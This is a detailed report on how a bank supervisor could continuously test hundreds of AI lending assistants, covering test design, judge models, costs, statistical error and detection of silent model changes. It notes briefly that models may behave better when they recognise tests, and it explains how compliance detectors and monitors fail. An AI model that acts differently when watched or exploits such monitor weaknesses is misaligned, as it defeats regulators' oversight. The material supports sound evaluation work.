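IMDA advises testers to set the pass mark before they see the results, so that they can't adjust it to fit them. It distinguishes limits that allow no failures from limits based on a comparison. Revealing another customer's balance would fall under the first kind, so a single case should raise an alert. Some tolerance is realistic for less serious faults. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and by default requires 95 per cent of responses to be safe, on the reasoning that most users are harmless and no application can resist every creative attack. With 200 items, a 95 per cent limit allows ten failures.

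A comparative limit might require an assistant to do at least as well as its previous version, a human adviser or similar products. A supervisor with results from 400 assistants can compare similar products much better than any single bank can. But if many banks buy the same model, they may all have the same fault, and each would look normal beside the others, so the supervisor also needs some absolute limits. IMDA lets each organisation set its own, which works for voluntary guidance but would let banks choose their own pass mark under a regulatory scheme.

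For each call, the supervisor should keep the question, the full reply, the time, the name of the assistant and model, and the score. It should also record which versions of the judge and scoring rule it used, because a change in either could otherwise look like a change in the assistant. In *Traccia*, Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial platform that links records to articles of the AI Act and stores each record with a hash, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if someone edits the record. Most of these researchers work for the company behind the platform. A hash cannot show that the record was complete when the firm created it.

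### Continuous assessment cycles

The most developed proposal for repeating these steps is TS 104 008, a technical specification published in January by ETSI, a European standards organisation. ETSI (2026) presents it as support for the monitoring that the AI Act requires of providers. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* describes how a cycle works. Software collects logs, test results and data samples, compares them with the limits, and updates the system's conformity status. A cycle starts on a schedule or after an event, such as a model update, a shift in the data or a drop in performance. If the firm makes a correction, the next cycle measures whether it worked.

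The specification leaves the firm under assessment to decide which requirements apply, turn them into metrics and run the cycles. Outside auditors can receive the results through a software interface, but those results would cover only what the firm chose to measure. A supervisor could use the same cycle and write the metrics itself. ETSI's announcement describes a procedure but gives no results from firms that have tried it.

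For repeat tests, IMDA suggests running a small subset at scheduled reviews and the same full tests again after a significant change, such as a new model or new instructions. This requires less testing than a full round every week. IMDA also recommends adding test items when user feedback reveals a gap. A supervisor may not know when a bank or provider makes a change, so it could put 20 fixed questions to each assistant every day and run the full tests on any assistant whose answers shift. The daily questions would add 8,000 calls a day, one hundredth of a full round.

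### Tools that public bodies can use

A supervisor would not have to write all this software itself. The most widely useful starting point is Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute made free to use and modify in May 2024. The *Inspect* page lists support for conversations over several turns, tool use and scoring by a model. According to the institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, more than 240 people have contributed to Inspect, and its users include other government institutions and the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research. The playbook adds guidance and code for the surrounding infrastructure, including a way to audit calls to model providers and control their cost.

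Agents that run code need an isolated environment, or sandbox. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, which limits what the agent can reach. The UK AI Security Institute helped the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation adopt these sandboxing tools.

A companion collection, Inspect Evals, has more than 200 ready-made tests, mostly for general abilities such as coding and reasoning, so a bank supervisor could use the framework but would have to write nearly all of its test items itself. According to the *Inspect Evals* page of Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, the organization now maintains the collection and accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance. A regulator that relied on these tests would want its own copy so that the maintainers' changes did not alter its measurements.

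Singapore's Moonshot is closer to the bank example because it tests finished applications. IMDA's *Project Moonshot* release notes describe a version that runs tests on a schedule or whenever a developer deploys an update, and saves the results in a format other software can read. It also includes agents that probe for weaknesses. The first tests cover question-answering applications and four of the five risks in the Starter Kit. They omit bias in decisions, which a credit supervisor would particularly want to measure. IMDA considers tests for such bias too dependent on context for a common benchmark. AI Verify, an older Singaporean toolkit for conventional AI, offers ten group fairness measures that IMDA says testers can also apply to language-model applications.

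Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025, automates multi-turn tests of AI models. A tester describes a scenario in ordinary language. One model then plays the user and simulates any tools the scenario needs, and another scores the transcript. Anthropic designed Petri mainly to look for behaviour such as deception, so a credit supervisor would need to supply its own scenarios and scoring criteria.

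Commercial platforms also exist, but they are priced for a single firm. Yang and colleagues list one from IBM at $36,000 a year for five use cases and 12,000 evaluations, whereas the supervisor makes 800,000 calls a week.

### What a round costs

AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. If each call uses 1,500 tokens and a million tokens cost 2 dollars, a round of 800,000 calls uses 1.2 billion tokens and costs 2,400 dollars, or 6 dollars for each assistant. The table adds the cost of the other work, and its figures for judging, agent tasks and staff time are assumptions for illustration.

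| Work | Assumption | Cost per weekly round | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single questions | 800,000 calls of 1,500 tokens | $2,400 | $124,800 |
| Automated judge for every reply | 800,000 calls of 2,000 tokens | $3,200 | $166,400 |
| A few agent tasks | 20 per assistant, 100,000 tokens each | $1,600 | $83,200 |
| Agent tasks instead of all single questions | 800,000 tasks of 100,000 tokens | $160,000 | $8.3 million |
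| Human check of a fixed sample | 1,000 replies, three minutes each at $60 an hour | $3,000 | $156,000 |
| Human check of 1 per cent of replies | 8,000 replies at the same rate | $24,000 | $1.2 million |

Agent tasks use many more tokens because the model rereads the conversation and the results of its tools at each step. Replacing every question with an agent task would multiply the bill by about 67. Running 20 agent tasks per assistant, only for the few properties that need them, costs less than the single questions. Paying people to read 1 per cent of the replies would cost ten times as much as the calls that produced them, and that cost depends on wages, so it won't fall when tokens get cheaper.

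A programme with single questions, a judge for every reply, 20 agent tasks per assistant and a fixed human sample would cost 10,200 dollars a round, or about 530,000 dollars a year. Asking each single question five times, to average out random variation, would add 9,600 dollars a round for the calls and 12,800 dollars if the judge scored every repeat.

Setting up the programme could cost more than running a year of single questions. At 15 minutes an item, writing 2,000 items takes 500 hours, or 30,000 dollars at the same wage. If an engineer needs two eight-hour days to connect each assistant, the 400 connections take 6,400 hours and cost 384,000 dollars, and each redesign of a bank's service would add to that cost. Requiring banks to offer the supervisor a common test interface would shift much of the connection cost to them and probably reduce the total.

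## Checking that the tests measure what they claim

The supervisor's software now produces 800,000 scores a week. A bank with a bad score will want to know whether the test measures what the law requires (validity) and whether the score would be the same if the supervisor ran the test again (reliability). A test can have one without the other. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, gives the example of an automated judge that marks every reply as compliant, so its verdicts never vary but it never detects a violation. Repeating such a test only makes the supervisor more certain of a wrong figure, so it makes sense to check validity first.

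### Whether the score matches the legal duty

*Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework by researchers at MIT, Stanford and Cornell Tech, starts with the claim a score is meant to support. The claim may concern something observable, such as whether an assistant states the right monthly repayment, or a construct, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines as a quantity that nobody can measure directly. For example, equal treatment of men and women is a construct, and the share of invented male-female pairs in which the man and woman get different recommendations is only an indicator of it.

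To check an automated test for unequal treatment, a supervisor first writes down what the test claims to measure, in words its lawyers accept, and lists what it leaves out, such as tone. This is done before any testing. Two specialists who have not seen the scoring rule then read 100 pairs of replies and decide from the law alone whether each pair shows unequal treatment. If they agree with each other but not with the software, the scoring rule needs work. Disagreement between the specialists probably means that the legal duty itself is unclear, which no software can settle. Next, an engineer alters a copy of an assistant so that it advises women to borrow less, and checks that the score gets worse.

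The last step is to compare the score with scores from other tests. Tests of the same construct should give similar results (convergent validity), and those results should differ from the results of tests of other things (discriminant validity). If the paired-customer test and the comparison of group error rates rank the banks in roughly the same order, both are more credible as measures of unequal treatment. If the paired-customer test mostly ranks banks by the length of their assistants' replies, it is probably picking up reply length, because longer replies have more ways to differ.

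Public benchmarks often lack a convincing link between their tasks and the property they are meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) examined construct validity in a systematic review of 445 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. It warns that weak links can misdirect policy if they go unnoticed, and it includes a checklist that a supervisor could apply to any benchmark before borrowing its questions.

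Official guidance covers only part of what the supervisor needs. On 30 January 2026, NIST published a draft of AI 800-2, its voluntary practices for automated benchmarks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST had not announced a final version by early December.

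Ten governments, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, built on the draft in July. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to define the construct precisely, read test items by hand where possible, and compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that a decision to automate can push evaluators towards whatever a machine scores easily. Software can count missing fee warnings far more easily than it can assess whether a loan suits a household, so a credit supervisor could end up monitoring fee warnings instead of suitability.

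The network's document does not cover tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which is what most of the supervisor's tests measure. It also does not cover attacks, agent tasks or the interpretation of results. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a newer draft, sets out four stages for designing an assessment around a particular use, which is closer to the supervisor's problem.

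### Detectors that ignore the rule

An automated judge given a legal duty and an assistant's reply may correctly report a violation because it compared the two, or only because the reply sounds like misconduct. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations by testing guard models, which are classifiers trained to flag unacceptable text, and activation probes, which measure a model's internal activity. One of the probes was their own.

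Their main data set has cases from 20 regulatory domains, such as data protection and finance, each with a rule and a scenario. Accuracy is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen violation as worse than a randomly chosen compliant case, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Their probe reached 0.952 with the correct rule, and 0.955 both with no rule and with a rule from an unrelated domain. None of the 20 domains showed a statistically significant drop. Accuracy fell to 0.563 when the probe received the rule without the scenario, so the experiment could detect a loss of information.

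One could object that the rule was unnecessary in those cases, because most of the scenarios described obvious misconduct. The researchers therefore built 200 sets of four cases in which neither the rule nor the scenario alone reveals the answer. In one set, a bank may use simplified checks on dormant accounts below a limit that depends on the type of customer:

| | Retail account with $2,500 | Institutional account with $2,500 |
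| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit of $1,000 for retail, $5,000 for institutional | Violation | Compliant |
| Limits swapped | Compliant | Violation |

Random guessing gets all four right 6.25 per cent of the time. Two widely used guard models, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, got all four right at most 0.5 per cent of the time, with accuracy of 0.50 to 0.52. These guards never receive the rule, so nobody should expect them to apply it. The result for Latent Policy Guard is more worrying, because its developers designed it to read a written policy. Its accuracy was 0.535. When the researchers replaced the violated rule with one that permitted the conduct, its verdict changed in only 7.1 per cent of the 182 cases it had flagged. Yet it cited the position of the governing rule correctly 91 to 95 per cent of the time. A citation in a compliance report is therefore poor evidence that the software applied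 the cited rule.

A general-purpose judge model with 8 billion parameters also performed at chance when it had to answer with a single token. When it could reason step by step first, it scored 0.849 and got all four cases right in about 74 per cent of sets. The researchers ran that version on only 40 sets, so that rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59 to 85 per cent, but the result shows that the cases are solvable. The judge was small by current standards, and a leading model that reasons before answering may do considerably better. Reasoning uses more tokens, so judging would cost more than the 3,200 dollars a round assumed earlier.

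The audit also casts doubt on the data that developers use to validate these tools. In four of seven public compliance benchmarks, a simple word-counting model with no access to the relation between rule and case predicted the labels so well that the benchmark cannot show whether a detector applies rules. One of the four is AIReg-Bench, the set of fictional system documents labeled by legal experts. Word counts from the documents alone reached 0.957, apparently because compliant and non-compliant documents differ in style. A tool that reads documentation could therefore score well on this benchmark without applying the AI Act.

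A supervisor can run a small version of the audit on its own judge. The supervisor takes 50 replies that the judge has marked as violations and has the judge score them again with the duty deleted, then with the duty reversed. To reverse "the assistant must mention the early repayment fee on loans over five years", the supervisor would change the ending to "on loans of five years or less". If verdicts that should change don't, that is evidence that they depend on the reply alone. The supervisor should do the same with replies marked as compliant, since a reassuring tone could also affect the verdict.

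### Real use, languages and customer groups

A score can match the duty and still be a poor measure of what customers experience, so the supervisor needs logs from at least some banks. It could have people check a random sample of real conversations at each of 20 banks for one fault, such as a missing fee warning, and compare the fault rates with those in the test. Banks that do worse on the test should also do worse in the logs, and when one rate rises after an update, the other should usually rise too. The two rates need not be equal, because testers deliberately ask difficult questions. OpenAI's replayed conversations did well on a check of this kind, but its tests with provocative prompts did badly.

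If the comparison fails, the most likely remedy is to rewrite the test items to resemble real messages in length, tone and difficulty. Rewriting will not help if a model can distinguish tests from real use and behaves better in tests. Banks that volunteer their logs are also a poor guide to other banks, since they may have less to hide.

Averages can hide poor results in one language. If 20 of the 200 items are in Turkish and the assistant fails two of them, the true failure rate in Turkish could be from about 1 to 32 per cent. For each language it wants to draw conclusions about, the supervisor needs a full set of items written or checked by credit specialists who speak that language. A literal translation may contain a lending term that no customer would use.

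The judge needs a separate check in each language too. If it wrongly flags 5 per cent of good replies in German and 12 per cent in Turkish, Turkish speakers will appear to get worse advice even if the advice is identical. People must label replies in both languages before anyone compares the scores. Dussert's test set has 45 cases in English and four in French, which Dussert acknowledges is too few to analyse by language. The judge also needs separate checks for customers who write in dialect, make many spelling mistakes or use very short messages.

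### Repeated runs, changed wording and related items

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which summarises the February 2026 report AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, which evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. A supervisor nearly always wants to know generalized accuracy, because customers will ask questions other than the 200 in its test. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider error bars, since another 200 questions would have given a somewhat different result.

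Repeating questions narrows those error bars less than adding new ones would. Suppose an assistant fails 8 per cent of the time on 200 items, with a 95 per cent margin of 3.8 points, and the supervisor asks every item five times. If failures occur at random across all replies, the 1,000 replies are as informative as single replies to 1,000 different items, and the margin falls to 1.7 points. If the assistant always fails the same 16 items, the margin stays at 3.8. Real assistants fall between these two cases.

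A simple way to calculate the error bar when a test repeats its items is to average the repeats for each item, then use the spread of those averages. *scBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological data, does this with three runs of each of its 394 tasks. Treating all 1,182 results as independent would be a mistake.

Items can also be related to each other. If a language model wrote five variations of each of 40 scenarios, the supervisor has 200 items but perhaps much less information than 200 independent items would provide. A standard formula from survey statistics multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variations per scenario and ρ is the correlation between results within a scenario. With five variations and a correlation of 0.5, the variance triples, so the 200 items provide as much information as about 67 independent ones, and the margin of error grows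 from 3.8 to 6.5 points.

NIST recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that estimates each system's ability and each question's difficulty from all the results together. It tried the method on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks. In many cases the error bars were narrower than with simple averages, but the method requires more assumptions, only some of which the evaluator can check. The supervisor's data suit the method unusually well because 400 assistants answer the same questions. The difficulty estimates also help find faulty test items. If almost every assistant fails a repayment question, for example, the stored answer may be wrong.

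The method also shows whether it is better to add questions to a test or repeat the existing ones. NIST compared two sets of reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83 per cent. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others, so a test like this needs more questions. On questions about logical validity, more of the variation came from inconsistent answers to the same question, so a test like this gains more from repeats.

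The choice of statistical method can affect how strong a finding looks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of scientific papers, and analysed the results both by averaging over each paper and by using a mixed model of individual comments with a term for each paper. For the difference in correctness between the top-rated human reviewer and GPT-5.2, averaging gave a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual limit of 0.05, while the mixed model gave one below 0.001. A supervisor should choose its method before it sees the scores, because a bank's lawyers will try the alternatives.

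The effect of wording on the verdict needs a separate test. The supervisor can have specialists write each question in three ways, confirm that the facts are the same, and count how often the verdict changes. As with the male-female pairs, repeating identical questions serves as the control. Customers phrase questions in many ways, so the average score over several wordings estimates their experience better than the score on any one.

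The judge also has to give stable results. Dussert asked four small models to assess replies by answering four yes-or-no questions, then changed the order of the questions. One model's agreement with the expected answers on data privacy fell from 77.5 to 52.5 per cent, which is close to chance. Another gave the same overall result of 51.5 per cent in every order, so it was nearly useless despite being stable.

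When the supervisor compares two judges, or two human specialists, it should allow for agreement by chance. If each marks 95 per cent of replies as compliant at random, they will agree on 90.5 per cent of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If two judges each mark 95 per cent of replies as compliant and agree on 93 per cent of them, their kappa is only about 0.26.

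### Correcting for the judge's errors

Even a good judge gives a biased estimate when faults are rare. Sensitivity is the share of real faults the judge flags, and specificity is the share of good replies it does not flag. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the judge will flag about 5 per cent of replies from an assistant that makes no mistakes.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adapts a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

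true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that the formula follows from the two ways a reply can be flagged. The observed flag rate is the share of replies that are faulty and caught by the judge, plus the share that are good but wrongly flagged. Solving that equation for the total share of faulty replies gives the correction.

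If the judge flags 8 per cent of one bank's replies, the corrected rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.03 / 0.85, which is 3.5 per cent. In 1,000 replies, the judge would correctly flag about 32 of the 35 faulty ones and wrongly flag about 48 of the 965 good ones, so most of its 80 flags would be false.

The correction removes the bias but widens the margin of error, because it divides the margin by 0.85 as well. With 200 items, the 95 per cent margin is about 4.4 points. The true rate could be anywhere from zero to 8 per cent, so the supervisor has no basis for saying that this bank's assistant is faulty.

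Testing more items helps, but only if the supervisor knows the judge's error rates precisely. The supervisor has to estimate these rates from replies that people have labelled, so the estimates have their own margin of error. The table keeps the corrected rate at 3.5 per cent and assumes that all items are independent.

| Test items | Source of the judge's error rates | 95% margin | Range for the true rate |
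| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | Assumed to be exact | 4.4 points | 0 to 8.0% |
| 2,000 | Assumed to be exact | 1.4 points | 2.1 to 4.9% |
| 2,000 | People label 200 good and 100 faulty replies | 3.7 points | 0 to 7.2% |
| 2,000 | People label 1,000 good and 100 faulty replies | 2.1 points | 1.4 to 5.6% |

With 2,000 items and a small human sample, the result still can't be distinguished from zero. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity, because most replies are good, so a small error in the false-flag rate applies to most of the data. The supervisor should therefore spend most of its labelling budget on good replies. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* also proposes a way to divide the labels between good and faulty replies to shorten the error bars.

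At the earlier rates, writing 1,800 more items for one property would cost 27,000 dollars once, and running them on all 400 assistants would add about 5,000 dollars a round for calls and judging. Labelling 1,100 replies would cost 3,300 dollars, but at a true fault rate of 3.5 per cent, people would have to read about 2,800 replies to find 100 faulty ones. Specialists could write faulty replies instead, but invented faults may be easier for the judge to detect than real ones, which would make its sensitivity look too high.

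A better judge could be the cheaper improvement. With a specificity of 0.99, it would flag only 4.1 per cent of the same bank's replies. If its error rates were known exactly, the margin on 200 items would be 3.1 points, just small enough for the interval to exclude zero. The correction stops being useful with a poor judge. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.60, the formula divides by 0.20, which multiplies every margin by five.

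The correction also assumes that the judge makes the same errors at every bank. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that evaluators can reuse one set of labels across models only under this assumption. Suppose one bank's assistant writes long, cautious replies that confuse the judge, and the specificity there is 0.92. Then a faultless assistant would score 8 per cent, so the corrected rate of 3.5 per cent is wrong.

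An alternative called PPI++ avoids the assumption by using human labels for replies from the system under test. Labeling 100 replies from each of 400 assistants for one property would take 2,000 hours and cost $120,000. As a compromise, a regulator could use the shared labels for the weekly scores and label a fresh sample of a bank's replies before acting against it. Weekly scores for 400 banks will include some that are bad by chance alone, which is another reason to label a fresh sample.

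### Disagreement among judges

Dussert, an independent researcher, proposes using several models as judges and treating disagreement between them as a possible sign that the law is unclear. In the open-source program GovLLM, a panel of models scores the same reply against criteria drawn from laws and official guidance. If the scores differ by more than a set amount, the software sends the reply to a person instead of taking a vote, because a majority of models has no authority to decide an unclear point of law.

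The evidence for this approach is thin, though it would appeal to a regulator. Dussert tested four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters as judges on 49 labelled replies covering five criteria. Their agreement with the expected answers ranged from 51.5 to 69.1 per cent, averaged over three question orders. Assigning each criterion to the model that did best on it raised the figure to 72.6 per cent. That gain is probably overstated, since Dussert chose and scored the assignments on the same cases. With about ten cases per criterion, the margin of error on a single criterion is close to 30 points. Dussert did not test whether disagreement between the judges identifies doubtful replies, and leaves that for later work.

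The main difficulty is judges that make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges each catch 90 per cent of faults. If their errors are independent, only one fault in 1,000 gets past all three. Now suppose that 8 per cent of faults are of a kind that none of them recognises. Each judge can still catch 90 per cent overall, but about 80 faults in 1,000 now get past all three. Because the judges agree on those faults, no person sees them.

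Automated judges are likely to share errors. When Dussert asked the small judges for a simple true or false, they tended to answer "true", meaning compliant, whatever the reply contained. Some described a violation in their explanation and then marked the reply as compliant. The detectors that Sadhu and colleagues tested had different designs, yet nearly all failed to apply the rule, so a panel of such detectors could agree almost perfectly and still be wrong.

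Reviewing disagreements between judges would also take a lot of work. If three judges each have a specificity of 0.95 and err independently, they will disagree on about 14 per cent of good replies. In a weekly round of 800,000 mostly good replies, people would have to read around 114,000, which would take 5,700 hours at three minutes each. Judges that tend to make the same errors would disagree less often, but partly because all three would sometimes make the same mistake and leave it undetected. The supervisor would have to read a sample of the disagreements, starting with those on serious faults.

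The supervisor should also read some replies on which the judges agree. If specialists check 300 random replies that every judge passed and find no faults, the fault rate among such replies is probably below 1 per cent. The check takes 15 hours and costs 900 dollars. Using judge models from different companies may help avoid shared mistakes, though the models may have learned from similar text. A method that works differently from the judges is more likely to make different mistakes. For a repayment figure, the supervisor can compare the judges' verdicts with a stored correct answer. For a required question, it can use TRAC's logical check of the order of events.

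## Watching many systems over time without too many false alarms

To find out how long an audit result stays accurate, Facchini ran the same audit three times in 13 months, making 248,400 calls to models from five providers. In each call, a model received a start-up's pitch and a founder's profile and was asked whether to invest and how much. In each comparison over time, the pitch stayed the same and the founders differed only in university and in name, which hinted at their sex and origin. The main result is about the extra money models gave founders from elite universities. Facchini chose this preference because it was large enough to follow over time, and does not claim that it is unfair.

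### What happened to one set of audit results

The first audit, in September 2025, covered four models. A year later, Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service used for the audit. OpenAI still offered GPT-4.1 under the same dated name, but in October 2026 it announced that it would shut the model down in January 2027.

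Founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 runs, including those with successor models, but the size of this bias changed. With GPT-4.1, it fell from about 17,000 to 13,000 euros in a year, and a separate advantage for founders with French names disappeared. The evidence is stronger for a change in the overall pattern than for either of these individual changes. A joint test of nine effects was significant, but no single effect passed the strictest analysis, which accounted for the study's use of only 36 names.

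In DeepSeek's successor model, the bias shifted from how much money founders received toward whether they were funded at all. The old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and the new one 33 points more often. Among founders who got funding, the gap in the amount shrank from about 30,000 to 9,000 euros, so a supervisor who tracked only the amounts would have recorded an improvement.

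Facchini repeated each model's run only once, which makes it hard to separate real changes from ordinary variation. The advantage that Claude Fable 5.1 gave elite founders rose from about 37,000 to 71,000 euros in five weeks, though the model's name and settings stayed the same. Anthropic may have changed the model, or the two runs may have differed by chance.

Facchini also read the companies' documentation to see how much warning they promise before they retire a model.

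| Company | Stated minimum notice | Notice for a model in the study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement yet |
| Google | None for stable versions | About 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Removal date found for DeepSeek-V3.1, but no notice date |

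The companies make these promises in documentation they can edit at any time. None of the contracts guarantees a stable model or a notice period. Since 8 October 2026, Google has answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced the switch in a changelog, but customers can't see it in the replies.

### When to test again

New York City requires employers to commission bias audits of AI hiring tools and accepts each result for up to a year. No provider promises a year's notice before changing its model, so Facchini argues that a change should trigger a new audit, and that providers should have to announce changes and identify the model version in every reply.

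This is a strong argument against yearly audits but a weaker one against weekly tests. Under the earlier cost assumptions, a supervisor could test all 400 assistants weekly for about 10,200 dollars a round, without waiting for anyone to announce a change. Triggers are still useful for deciding when to spend staff time, which is the scarcer resource. But they can't be the only reason to test, because nobody announced anything before the jump in Claude's results.

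Providers' announcements of model changes are also unreliable. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine providers on what their public documents and interfaces reveal. Seven published quantitative safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them was the one in the safety report. Eight kept a changelog, but only two flagged safety-relevant changes in it. DeepSeek used one model name for ten successive releases over 19 months. One person did the scoring, though a co-author checked the evidence. Providers seem to be choosing not to make model versions verifiable, since the hosting company Replicate already labels each version with a hash.

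Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers with different consequences. A large shift in a model's abilities or refusals would require a full re-evaluation. A measurable shift in its answers to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation. A change to a component, such as the instructions, filter or document search, would require a logged notice. These notices would be especially useful to a bank supervisor, because banks make many of those changes themselves and no provider's changelog would mention them. The numerical thresholds are only illustrations, and nobody has tested the scheme.

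*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an AI agent whenever its provider releases a new version, until the agent has passed its checks again, because the old baseline no longer applies. That may suit an agent that can move customers' money, but for an assistant that explains loans, it would interrupt the service at every update and give banks a reason to put off security fixes.

*RADE* (2026) recommends running both a permanent and a fresh set of test items after a change, then calculating the share of requests for which the type of outcome differs, for example an answer instead of a refusal. If that share is 6 per cent, someone should read those cases, but the change may be an improvement. The share does not count right answers that have become wrong, so the supervisor also needs the ordinary scores.

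### Detecting a changed or substituted model

When nobody announces a change, the supervisor can look for one in the replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test of whether two sets of replies come from the same model. An auditor chooses 20 to 25 prompts and collects about ten replies to each from the interface under test, and the same number from a reference, such as a copy of the model on the auditor's own computer. Software lines up pairs of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions at which the text matches. If one model wrote everything, replies from different sets should match about as often as replies from the same set. The test measures the difference:

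distance = (average match within set A) + (average match within set B) − 2 × (average match between A and B)

To decide whether a distance is too large to be chance, the software can shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and recalculate the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than 95 per cent of the shuffled ones, the test reports a difference.

In simulations, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a difference that exists, was 77.4 per cent. The differences included compression, which makes a model cheaper to run, and hidden watermarks in a model's text. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial interfaces to four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. Eleven differed from the models Meta had published. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Liang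 co-founded Together AI, which was tested and passed, but the researchers disclosed this and did not share results with any of the companies before publication.

The supervisor has no copy of a closed model such as GPT-4.1 to use as a reference, but it can use replies it saved on the day of its last full test. The same calculation then detects change over time.

A provider might also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test whose questions do not form a recognisable pattern, so that a provider cannot easily spot them and answer with the genuine model. Substitution is difficult to detect because honest providers also run the same model with different settings. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, reports results for versions of the two earlier tests that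 its developers adapted to tolerate such settings. With 200 requests, neither test ever detected a provider that substituted another model 10 per cent of the time.

The company's own test measures how surprising each reply would be coming from the claimed model, adjusts for shifts that affect all replies together, and counts the remaining outliers. It requires the claimed model's weights, which rules out closed models. It wrongly flagged honest interfaces at most 6.9 per cent of the time and detected 10 per cent substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, it never detected the substitute, an earlier release of the same model. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence of honesty. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied model equality testing to unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns against treating a pass as certification.

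Detecting a change is much cheaper than identifying the model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 interfaces every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the possible first tokens of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes. Four of the companies they asked about earlier changes either did not answer or declined to give details. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year per interface, compared with 146 dollars for model equality testing. However, only 23 per cent of the interfaces they could reach on a large marketplace returned these probabilities.

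*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only the text a model returns. It searches for prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to begin with either of two tokens. At the lowest randomness setting, the model still alternates between the two. After even a tiny change to the model, it usually returns the same one every time. The researchers monitored 53 interfaces daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public changelog entry about Together AI redirecting requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one.

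These methods suit the models behind the assistants better than the assistants themselves, since a bank's customer can't turn down the randomness or see the probabilities. The supervisor could open its own accounts with the providers. If the 400 banks relied on 60 interfaces in total, hourly checks with the text-only method would cost about $132 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. An alert would show that a model or its equipment had changed, but not what had changed, and the supervisor would still have to test the advice to find out whether customers were worse off.

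### How many alerts are real

With 400 assistants and ten properties, the supervisor runs 4,000 tests a week. If each test has the usual 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm when nothing is wrong, faultless assistants would produce about 200 false alarms a week. Over a year of weekly tests, a faultless assistant has a 93 per cent chance of at least one false alarm on any given property.

Suppose that 1 per cent of the measured properties, or 40, have really worsened, and that the tests have 80 per cent power. The supervisor gets 32 real alerts and 198 false ones, so only 14 per cent of the alerts are real. Retesting each flagged property with new items removes most of the false alarms.

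| Stage | Real problems still flagged, out of 40 | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First test | 32 | 198 | 14% |
| After one independent re-test | About 26 | About 10 | 72% |
| After two | About 20 | Fewer than 1 | 98% |

Each re-test also discards real problems, and after two re-tests the supervisor has lost half of them. A larger re-test would discard fewer, and it is feasible because only 230 properties need one. If the re-test had a power of 95 per cent instead of 80, one re-test would keep about 30 of the 40 problems, and 75 per cent of the remaining alerts would be real.

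The calculation holds only if the re-test is independent of the first test. If the supervisor reuses the same items, an assistant that failed an unrepresentative handful will probably fail them again. If the automated judge misreads one bank's writing style, it will do so both times.

Alerts are also more likely to be real after a known change. If a provider's update made 10 per cent of properties worse instead of 1 per cent, the first test would produce 320 real alerts and 180 false ones, so 64 per cent would be real before any re-test. This is a better argument for Facchini's proposal than the cost of testing.

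### Tests that stay valid however often the supervisor looks

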